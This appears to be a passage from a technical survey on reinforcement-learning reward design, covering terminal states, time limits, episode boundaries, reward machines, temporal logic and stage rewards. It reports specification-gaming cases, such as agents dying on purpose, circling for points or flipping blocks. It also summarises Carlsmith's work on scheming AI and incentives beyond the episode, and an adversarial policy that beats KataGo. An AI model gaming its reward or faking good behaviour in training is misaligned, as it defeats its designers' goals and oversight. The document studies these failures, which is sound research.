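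| Task | Can a fall end the episode? | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The table fits the earlier findings better than Wang suggests. Wang concludes that the positive formula works well in general and that this conflicts with those findings. But the three formulas do about equally well when a fall can't end the episode. When it can, the positive formula has the advantage of a built-in reward for staying up, and the early run of negative rewards that Kostrikov and colleagues described probably hurts the neutral formula.

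Another remedy is to make ending the episode look worse than continuing it. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, replaces the usual terminal value of zero with an estimate of what the final state would be worth if the episode continued, minus a correction that shrinks when the situation seems to have settled down. This value can still be above zero when rewards are positive, but it is normally below zero when they are negative, so the agent can no longer avoid future losses by failing early. One test was balancing a double pendulum, with a constant added to the rewards to make them all positive or all negative. With a terminal value of zero, one algorithm scored about 5,500 when rewards were positive and 36 when they were negative. With Kobayashi's terminal values, it scored about 8,000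 and 6,000.

The method lowers the value of successes as well as failures, so it can also discourage an agent from finishing. Kobayashi accepts this because an agent that keeps exploring after a success does less harm than one that keeps repeating a failure. The results on other tasks were mixed. When an arm had to reach a target under negative rewards, the same algorithm scored −11.4 with Kobayashi's values and −8.6 with the usual value of zero.

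### Time limits

Almost every training program stops an episode after some number of steps. The limit may be a real deadline, as in a game played against the clock. More often it is only there to move the agent to a new starting position, so that it sees more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two cases need different treatment and that common practice had confused them.

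The difference lies in how training updates its value estimates. After an ordinary step, the estimate for the current state moves towards

r + γ × V(next state)

No reward follows a terminal state, so the target for a step that ends in one is r alone. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step and could walk forever. At γ = 0.99, its discounted future rewards add up to 100. If time runs out and the program records a terminal state, the target for the last step is 1. For the same pose in the middle of an episode, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The robot's observations don't include the time remaining, so both targets apply to the same observed state, and the estimate ends up between them.

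If the time limit is only a convenience, the learning target at a timeout should still include the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. If the deadline is real, setting that value to zero is correct, but the agent's input must include the time left. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but then loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't observe the time left can do no better than never jumping.

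In their grid with two goals, this choice changes how the agent behaves. Reaching one goal gives a reward of 50 and the other 20, each move gives −1, staying still gives 0, and the episode stops after three steps. An agent trained in the standard way, with timeouts recorded as terminal and no clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far to reach in time. With a clock, the agent went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed still. With bootstrapping, it always headed for the goal with the reward of 50, which is right if the task has no deadline.

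A time limit also changes how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car in a slow queue can wait, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place, or overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Suppose the car is one place from its exit. With one step left, it should overtake, since 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, it should wait, since waiting first and overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking straight away and trying again if nothing happens succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

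Treating a time limit set for convenience as a real deadline can produce odd behaviour. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained it some distance but would have ended in a fall. With bootstrapping and a limit of 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Bootstrapping depends on good estimates for states near the cut-off, and an agent that always starts in the same place may never visit the states that come later, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. *Learning to Locomote (2020)* also reports clear gains from bootstrapping at timeouts, especially for simulated robots that often reach the limit, and notes that this choice is often undocumented in published work.

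In a game with a winner and a loser, the designer must also decide how to score a timeout. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and an agent in a poor position can either attack, with a 30% chance of winning, or stall until the time limit. The expected reward for attacking is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If a timeout counts as a draw worth 0, the agent should stall. If it counts as a loss, the agent should attack, even with a 1% chance of winning. If the limit is only a convenience, the timeout can be scored at the position's estimated value of −0.4, and stalling gains nothing apart from the effect of discounting. This last option suits training but doesn't settle who won, so an evaluation would have to report unfinished games separately.

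### A life, a level or a whole game

Many video games give the player several lives and several levels, so an episode could reasonably cover one life, one level or the whole game. The choice affects how much reward the agent loses by dying. Suppose an agent earns an average of 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so its discounted future reward is about 100. Losing the first of three lives reduces this to zero if the episode covers one life, but barely changes it if the episode covers the whole game, because the next life starts at once and the end of the game is too far away to matter.

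In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the arcade game Space Invaders. They ended its episode at each lost life rather than at the end of the game, but let the game continue from the same point. An agent trained this way has a strong reason to stay alive, even if the game has no penalty for dying. It also has no reason to give up a life for later points, even when doing so would raise the final score.

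In Road Runner, where the player collects points while running from a coyote, the episode continued after a death, and agents learned to die on purpose. Dying at a precise moment near the end of the first level sends the player back to repeat part of it, and the agent earned more by repeating that part than it could on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck, since someone who learned the second level would eventually do better. Ending the episode at each death would have removed the extra points from the agent's return. If the episode had instead ended with each level, completing the level would have cut off all further points, and without a large enough reward for completion, the agent would have done better to stay on the first level for as long as the points lasted.

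### The span over which training applies pressure

A designer can declare that an episode ends at a certain point, but training may still reward behaviour for its effects after that point. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is the natural unit a designer picks, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

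Carlsmith's example is an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. Over 100 days, always giving would earn 990 and always taking would earn 100, but an agent trained to maximize only the current day's reward should take. Carlsmith reports that when Krueger and colleagues ran this experiment in 2020, simple policy-gradient agents learned to take. Some agents trained by Q-learning learned to give almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored all reward from later days.

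Carlsmith says the likely reason is that Q-learning estimates an action's value from the average reward received when taking it. An agent that gives on most days usually also receives 10 for having given the day before. These rewards raise its average for giving, even though that day's giving did not earn them. The effect depended on the settings, and Carlsmith says he does not fully understand the details.

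Selection outside the main training loop can also favour behaviour that sacrifices one episode for a later one. If a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, the selection favours any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to improve its chances in that one. Carlsmith therefore recommends examining the training process closely and running experiments, instead of assuming that the declared episode is the effective one. The Space Invaders arrangement is worth checking, since each life began in the situation the previous life had left.

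Even if training responds only to what happens within an episode, the trained model can pursue goals that extend beyond it. For example, an agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn to pursue gold coins over all time, if that goal earns as much reward in those ten minutes as a goal limited to them.

### Agents that can end the episode

Some agents can end the episode themselves, as a language model does when it declares a task finished. In Go, a well-studied example, players take turns placing stones or passing, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Passing is therefore a mistake for a player who is behind under the scoring rule, if the opponent can then end the game by passing too.

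In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The games used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal scoring system for computer Go, under which a player gets no points for an empty area that also borders the other side's stones. The opponent secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them before counting. KataGo could have captured them but passed instead. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and won on the points from its corner.

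This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that it chose moves from its network without looking ahead. Training the opponent took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and the opponent otherwise played badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rule, so its early pass was a mistake under its own reward. The reward was correct, but self-play had evidently not taught KataGo when it was safe to pass.

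Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that was already secure. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule weakened KataGo's play only slightly, since KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither used search.

The rule corrected the way the game ended but left other weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues trained a new opponent against the protected version of KataGo, it learned instead to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

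In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions of this kind as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the ring-building opponent won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. After further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. Each gain in its win rate now took more computation, so Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

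## Writing down a goal made of several events

The instruction "fetch the key, open the door, reach the exit" has at least five readings:

- All true at the end: when the episode stops, the agent holds the key, the door is open and the agent is on the exit square.
- Any order: the agent fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the exit at some point, in whatever order.
- In order: the agent fetches the key, later opens the door, and later still reaches the exit.
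- In order, no alarm: the same, but the agent also never steps on a square that sets off an alarm.
- In order, then stay: the agent does the three things in order and remains on the exit until time runs out.

In the standard version of *Door Key*, the locked door enforces the order, so the designer can ignore most of these differences. Now suppose the door is unlocked, the agent can drop the key, one square sets off an alarm, and every episode runs to its time limit. In the table, a 1 means the agent succeeds under that reading.

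| What the agent does | All true at the end | Any order | In order | In order, no alarm | In order, then stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key, door, exit, stay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| door, key, exit, stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key, door, drop key, exit, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| key, alarm, door, exit, stay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| key, door, exit, leave | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is different, and the instruction doesn't specify which one is right. If the agent needs the key only to open the door, dropping it afterwards is harmless, and "all true at the end" wrongly fails the agent. If the agent was meant to bring the key out, the other four readings wrongly pass an agent that dropped it.

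Even "in order" needs more detail. An agent that visits the exit, goes back for the key, opens the door and returns to the exit has still done the three things in order. A designer who wants to rule this out has to forbid reaching the exit before the door is open.

### Rewards that depend only on the current state

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *Door Key*, the state includes the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. An agent that follows the intended order, one that opens the door before fetching the key and one that sets off the alarm on the way all end up in the same state, so they all receive the same reward for arriving at the exit.

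The designer can fix some cases by adding rewards or penalties elsewhere. With a penalty of 1 for the alarm square, an agent that crosses it once and then reaches the exit gets a total of 0. But an agent that crosses it once and never reaches the exit gets −1, although the goal "in order, no alarm" counts both as ordinary failures. The penalty therefore changes the indifference points that the designer chose for success and failure.

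Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist for each of three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that under a Markov reward function, any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. If always moving left and always moving up are both optimal, then so is moving left on some squares and up on others, which the task rules out.

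Another of their examples has two states, and the agent must choose a different action in each. In a simplified version, a robot passes two junctions and should turn left at exactly one of them, but its state at the second junction doesn't record which way it turned at the first. Let a and b be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and c and d the same for the second. The acceptable routes return a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones return a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable routes can't both return more than the unacceptable ones.

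If a robot makes two turns and should turn left at least once, a reward of 1 for each left turn separates good routes from bad. The return is 2 for two left turns, 1 for one and 0 for none. But this reward also favors two left turns over one, which isn't part of the goal. The three acceptable routes would have equal returns only if left and right earned the same reward at each turn, and then turning right twice would have the same return too.

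Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for a finite environment and a task, either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time but needs an exact description of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments, but no single function that works in both. When the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every setting produced some sets that no reward function could express.

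*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that use only the environment's existing states. If the robot's state at the second junction included its first turn, the designer could give a reward of 1 for turning the other way and 0 for turning the same way.

Missing history also misleads a model that judges progress from pictures. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to estimate an agent's progress in reaching a triangle and then a circle. The model saw the frames of each episode in shuffled order. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the frames, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the grid displayed visited objects in yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers split each episode at the triangle and had the model judge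 the two parts separately.

### Reward machines

A reward machine adds the missing history to the state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it over a set of events that a program can detect. In its simple form, it consists of

- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀
- a set F of terminal states
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of events at the current step
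- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) works out σ from the environment's state before the step, the action and the state after it.

A machine for "in order, no alarm" needs three states besides the terminal ones. The table gives the next machine state for each event.

| Machine state | Agent picks up key | Agent opens door | Agent steps onto exit | Alarm goes off |
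|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Key | Start | Start | Failure |
| Key | Key | Door | Key | Failure |
| Door | Door | Door | Success | Failure |

The agent receives a reward of 1 for the step to Success and 0 for every other step. Success and Failure both end the episode. If failure should be treated as worse than running out of time, the designer can add a penalty to the step to Failure.

Suppose the door is unlocked and the agent opens it before fetching the key:

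| Event | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens door | Start | Start | 0 |
| picks up key | Start | Key | 0 |
| steps onto exit | Key | Key | 0 |
| goes back, closes door and opens it again | Key | Door | 0 |
| steps onto exit | Door | Success | 1 |

On both visits to the exit, the agent holds the key and the door is open, so the environment's state is identical. The agent receives a reward of 0 on the first visit and 1 on the second because the machine's state is different.

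This run also shows a doubtful choice in the labels, since the agent has to go back and reopen a door that was already open. If the designer only wanted the agent to have the key before leaving, the door label should be true whenever the door is open, not only when the agent opens it. The machine would then move from Key to Door on the step after the agent picked up the key, and the agent would receive a reward of 1 on its first visit to the exit.

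The reward is now Markov with respect to the pair of environment state and machine state, so standard algorithms can learn from it. The policy needs both states as input. In a grid with 200 environment states, the three active machine states give 600 combinations to learn about.

A learner that knows the machine can reduce this work. Suppose the agent earns 0 for stepping onto the exit while the machine is in Start. The learner can calculate that the same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in Door, and update its estimate for Door too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a counterfactual experience. The calculation can go wrong when completing a stage changes the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of boxes that disappear from the grid when the agent collects them. The learner can't tell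 from a later visit to the empty square what would happen if the agent still needed that box.

The final payment can also depend on what happened earlier. In a mining task from Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the agent must find equipment, then ore, then a market. Arriving at the market pays 1 if the agent has gold and 1.1 if it has platinum, and nothing if it skipped the equipment. (A designer can also attach bonuses to earlier transitions, which creates incentives of its own.)

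A finite machine can distinguish only a finite number of kinds of history. It can require an agent to ring a bell five times, with one state for each ring, but it can't base the reward on the number of rings if that number has no upper limit.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for conditions on sequences of events, and a program can translate its formulas into machines. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses a version for finite runs, which suits tasks with episodes. Its two basic operators are "next" and "until". "Next p" means that p holds at the following step. "p until q" means that q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that. "Eventually p" means that p holds now or later, and "always p" means that p holds now and at every later step.

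Here "exit" means that the agent is on the exit square, while "key" and "door" mean the moments when it picks up the key and opens the door.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any order | eventually key, and eventually door, and eventually exit |
| In order | eventually (key and eventually (door and eventually exit)) |
| In order, no alarm | the formula for "in order", and always not alarm |
| No visit to the exit before the door is opened | (not exit) until door |
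| In order, then stay | eventually (key and eventually (door and eventually always exit)) |

On a finite run, the formula for staying, "eventually always exit", only requires the agent to be on the exit at the last step, because there are no later steps in which it could leave. An agent that wanders off and returns just before time runs out therefore satisfies the formula. To require a stay of five steps, the designer has to write out all five with "next" or add machine states that count them.

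Signal temporal logic, a related notation for measured quantities, adds time intervals to operators such as "always", so a formula can require a condition to hold throughout a five-second interval. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses such formulas as the events of a reward machine, so that a condition like "the agent has been on the exit for five seconds" can trigger a single transition.

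One way to turn a formula into a machine is to rewrite it after every step as the condition that the rest of the run must meet. For "in order", the machine starts with the whole formula. Once the agent has the key, the formula becomes "eventually (door and eventually exit)". After the agent opens the door, only "eventually exit" remains, and when it reaches the exit, the formula becomes "true". Each different remaining condition is a state of the machine, and the agent gets the reward when the machine moves to "true". If the formula includes "always not alarm", an alarm changes the formula to "false", which is the failure state. An "always" condition can't become true before the run ends, so the designer has to end the episode at the exit or withhold the reward until time runs out.

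Every formula over finite runs has an equivalent machine, but in the worst case the machine's size is double-exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. Umili and colleagues say that the machines are often quite small in practice, while Gómez Ruiz and colleagues say that translation typically produces large ones. The kind of goal probably explains some of this disagreement, since stages in a fixed order need few machine states and stages that can be completed in any order need many.

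### Goals without a time limit

Temporal logic was originally a language for describing runs that never end. On such a run, "eventually always exit" means the agent at some point reaches the exit and stays there forever, and "always eventually exit" means it keeps returning to the exit forever. These goals suit a robot that patrols a building, but they are hard to turn into rewards.

Suppose the agent should keep returning to the exit forever, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there, with γ = 0.9. A policy that spends the first 20 steps on the exit and then falls into a pit has a return of 8.8. A policy that visits the exit every tenth step forever has a return of only 0.6, even though it is the one that meets the goal.

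*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) showed that an earlier method of translating such goals into rewards could lead to the wrong policy. In the paper's replacement, each visit to the exit has a small probability of ending the run with a reward of 1, and there is no other reward. If that probability is 1%, the policy that falls into the pit gets an average reward of 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, and the policy that keeps returning gets 1. The method is guaranteed to work only if the probability is small enough, and the threshold depends on details of the environment that the learner isn't given.

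Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved a more general limit in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In an unrestricted environment, a learning algorithm can guarantee that its policy will probably be close to the best after a finite amount of experience only if whether the formula is true can always be determined within a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the goal is never to set off an alarm, and each step in a corridor has a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off. An agent that walks there for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of hearing no alarm, in which case it can't distinguish the corridor from a safe one. But if it walks there forever, the alarm is certain to go off. If the goal covers only 200 steps, the risk is about 0.0002, and mistaking the corridor for a safe one hardly matters. A goal of reaching the exit "eventually" has the same problem, and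 requiring the agent to reach it "within 200 steps" avoids it.

### Stages in any order

Ten stages in a fixed order need 11 machine states, one for each number of completed stages from 0 to 10. If the agent can complete the stages in any order, the machine has to record which ones are complete, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A translation that also keeps a separate state for each order of completion needs about 9.9 million.

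Levina and colleagues studied an agent that had to deliver boxes on a 10×10 grid. Their ordinary reward machines kept separate states for different orders of completing the stages, and the experiments ran out of memory with more than five boxes. Their first improvement labels each state with the list of remaining stages, so that a program can merge states that differ only in the order in which stages were completed.

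Their second improvement is the coupled reward machine, in which the agent learns one policy for each stage, so ten stages need ten policies however many combinations there are. The agent also records the fewest steps it has needed to finish from each machine state, and uses these figures to choose the next stage. In an example with two boxes, finishing takes 12 steps if the agent fetches box 1 first and 10 if it fetches box 2 first, so it fetches box 2 first. The table of step counts still grows with the number of combinations, but it takes much less time to learn than the policies.

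Learning the stages separately can produce policies that are quick at each stage but slow overall. In one of Levina and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to touch several moving balls, and it may do better to slow down before touching one so that it is well placed for the next. The researchers therefore make the reward for a stage depend on the length of the whole episode. When they gave a fixed reward of 1 per stage instead, the agent settled on worse policies.

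### Errors in detecting events

One wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Suppose a detector wrongly reports an alarm on 1% of steps. In 63% of 100-step episodes, it will report at least one false alarm, and the machine will record a failure by an agent that did nothing wrong. A false report that the agent has reached the exit is worse for training, because the machine then rewards a success that never happened.

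Parac and colleagues measured this problem using Google's Gemma-4-31B model as the labelling function. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, the model's accuracy was 99.3% on whether a cube was inside a drawer, 74.6% on whether the drawer was open, and 59.0% on whether a window was fully open. The window was fully open only 36.1% of the time, so always answering "no" would have been 63.9% accurate.

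To limit the damage, they replaced the machine's single current state with a probability for each state. The calculation uses the measured error rates of each label and what is physically possible. For example, if the drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a report that a locked drawer is open barely changes the probabilities. The reward for each step is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far. The table compares the success rates of agents trained with this method, with imperfect labels treated as correct, and with correct labels.

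| Robot task | Labels taken at face value | Probabilities | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Using probabilities compensated for the poor labels in every task except closing and locking, the only one that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window. The method reduces labelling work but still needs some correctly labelled trajectories to measure the error rates.

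In a simple grid where labels were almost always right, the researchers added errors on purpose. When they flipped 2% of labels, agents trained on labels at face value succeeded in 55% of episodes on a task with ordering rules and 70% on a task with forbidden objects. Agents trained with probabilities instead succeeded in 79% and 85% of episodes, respectively.

Despite these errors, asking the model about single events worked much better than asking it about the whole goal. On the grid task "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", agents trained with the reward machine succeeded every time. Agents succeeded in 14% of episodes when the model judged only whether they had completed the whole task, and in 31% when it estimated their overall progress.

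### Machines written by models or learned by agents

Parac and colleagues also had the same model write the machines from plain-language descriptions. The model first listed the events for a group of tasks, then wrote a small machine for each part of a task, and a program combined these small machines. Over 12 tasks with ten attempts each, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to ones experts had written. The other six were malformed, for example because they had two next states for the same event. When the researchers supplied the list of events, all 120 were equivalent.

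The model was less reliable when it had to write the whole machine at once. Even with the experts' list of events, only 87 of 120 machines were equivalent, and it failed in all ten attempts on each of three robot tasks that could be done in several orders. The agents trained with machines that experts had written, so the experiments don't show how well an agent would learn from a generated one. Most of the descriptions also stated the order explicitly, as in "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", so a high score on them doesn't mean a model would choose the intended reading of a vaguer instruction.

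Other methods learn the machine from the rewards an agent receives. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, start with a one-state machine. Whenever its predicted rewards differ from the actual ones, the program stores that episode and searches for a new machine that fits all the stored episodes. The transitions use formulas about the environment's state, such as whether a coordinate lies between two values, so nobody has to write a labelling function. They report the same results as with existing reward-machine methods, which require a labelling function.

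Random variation in rewards makes these machines harder to learn. If the price of gold changes from one episode to the next, a method that must fit every reward exactly finds either no machine or a huge one that reproduces the noise. Corazza and colleagues, in a longer version of a 2022 paper, look instead for the smallest machine whose average rewards lie within a known margin of the observed ones. Their method can separate two kinds of outcome only if the noise doesn't hide the difference between their average rewards.

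A learned machine can help an agent learn faster and show a designer what the current reward function rewards. But it reproduces that reward function, including its mistakes. If the environment rewards an agent for walking through an unlocked door without the key, an accurate learned machine will do the same.

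## Rewarding the stages on the way to the goal

If only reaching the exit earns a reward, an untrained agent with a 5% chance of passing each of three stages receives one about once in 8,000 episodes. If picking up the key also earned a reward, the agent would receive one about once in 20 episodes. After learning to fetch the key reliably, it would open the door in about one episode in 20, and could then learn that stage too. The drawback is that the agent now earns reward for something other than reaching the goal.

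### How much stage rewards speed up learning

Zhai and colleagues added rewards at two squares along the way in the four-by-four grid, where value had taken eight sweeps to spread back from the exit to the start. With these rewards, three sweeps were enough. They proved that such rewards reduce the number of sweeps needed from the distance to the exit to the longest gap between consecutive rewards. If the exit is 100 steps away and the agent passes a rewarded stage every ten steps, it needs ten sweeps instead of 100.

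The proof shows that the agent still learns the shortest path if every route passes through all the stages in the same order and the agent can enter each stage only once per episode. In a maze with a single route, agents trained by Q-learning for 36 episodes reached the exit in 100 of 100 trials with stage rewards and in 10 of 100 without them. In a grid with three routes blocked by locked doors, the figures after 40 episodes were 90 and 3.

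When there are several routes to the goal, stage rewards can encourage detours. In another grid, the shortest route took 12 steps, and the agent earned 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. With a reward of 10 for the exit and γ = 0.9, agents settled on a 24-step route that earned 12 in stage rewards. With a reward of 1,000 for the exit, they averaged 12.2 steps and about 4.5 in stage rewards. The larger exit reward led to shorter routes only because discounting reduced it with every extra step. Without discounting, both routes would earn the full exit reward, so the longer one would earn more in total, however large the exit reward.

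### Stage rewards for robots

Many robot tasks divide into stages. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, describe opening a cabinet door as grasping the handle, opening the door far enough and holding it still. A short program can test whether the robot has reached each stage. The simplest reward, given at every step, is the number of the current stage: 0 before the robot grasps the handle, 1 while it holds the handle, 2 once the door is open and 3 once the door is also still.

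The stage number doesn't tell the robot whether it is getting closer to the next stage. Mu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier for each stage to distinguish attempts that got beyond it from attempts that didn't. The reward for a state s in stage k is

k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s))

where Dₖ is the classifier's output. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so the classifier can raise or lower the reward by at most a third. Any state in stage 2 therefore earns more than any state in stage 1.

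The researchers learned these rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new agents on others. For picking up and placing objects, they learned the reward on 74 objects and trained new agents on about 1,600. The learned rewards worked better than the stage number alone in all three kinds of task, and about as well as hand-written rewards in two. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors took its developers over a month and had over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers. The new method needed only two tests of whether a stage was complete, because the benchmark already supplied the third. The method did depend on having several stages. When the researchers merged the three stages of picking and placing into one, the learned reward failed to train agents on new objects.

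Whether a reward for each step spent in a stage encourages the robot to finish also depends on what happens after success. Mu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, so staying in stage 2 forever, at 2 per step, is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10, and staying in the success state, at 3 per step, is worth 15. The robot therefore gains by reaching success if it can remain there. If success ended the episode, the robot would receive 3 only once, less than a third of the 10 it could get by staying in stage 2.

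### Staying at a stage instead of finishing

Suppose the agent earns 10 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, and 0.2 for each step it spends beside the open door. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 20, but walking out is worth only 10.

A time limit doesn't solve this problem. Waiting one more step earns 0.2 and lowers the value of the exit reward by 1%, or 0.1. The agent therefore does best to wait until the last possible step and then exit. To remove the incentive to wait, the reward per step must be below (1 − γ) times the exit reward, which is 0.1 here. If the designer doesn't discount rewards, any positive reward per step is too large.

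In the Pacman experiment of Zhai and colleagues, the agent received rewards for winning and for eating pellets. Adding a reward of 1 for every step it survived cut its win rate after 2,500 episodes from 98.4% to 12.9%, because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an event the agent can repeat should earn a small reward compared with the goal, while an event that can happen only once may safely earn more. They cite OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. The program received a reward of 5 for winning, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 0.006 for gaining gold. Each tower can be destroyed only once, while gold is gained throughout the game.

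Researchers have encountered the problem since at least the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent received reward for moving closer to the goal, and learned to circle it at varying distances without arriving. An agent can accumulate reward by circling in this way whenever the reward for moving closer exceeds the penalty for moving away.

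In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to lift a block and stack it on another, so they rewarded the arm for the height of the block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

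These three cases need different corrections. Rewarding each target only once would stop the boat from circling, and penalizing movement away from the goal would stop the bicycle from circling. The robot arm needed a different measurement, because the flip would have earned even a one-time reward.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Nobody had chosen to reward the agent for standing there, so there was no line of code to correct.

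### When means earn reward as ends

Marklund and colleagues give a general account of this failure. They distinguish a "terminal goal", which a person values as an end in itself, from an "instrumental goal", which the person values because it leads to something else. This sense of "terminal" is unrelated to a terminal state. In their main example, the process continues forever, even after the agent reaches the terminal goal.

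The example has three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step, so leaving takes 1/ε steps on average.
- The instrumental goal comes next and gives a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves on completes a cycle in 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1 each time, so its average reward is

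(M − 1) ÷ (1/ε + 2)

The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose M = 20 and the designer sets the reward for the middle state to 1 instead of −1, to encourage the agent to pass through it. This incorrect reward is called a proxy. The agent earns a proxy reward of 1 for each step it stays in the middle state, and 1 + 20 = 21 for each full cycle.

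| | ε = 1/100 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a cycle | 102 steps | 17 steps |
| Proxy reward per step for moving on | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Proxy reward per step for staying | 1 | 1 |
| What the agent should do under the proxy | stay | move on |
| True reward per step that results | −1 | 1.12 |

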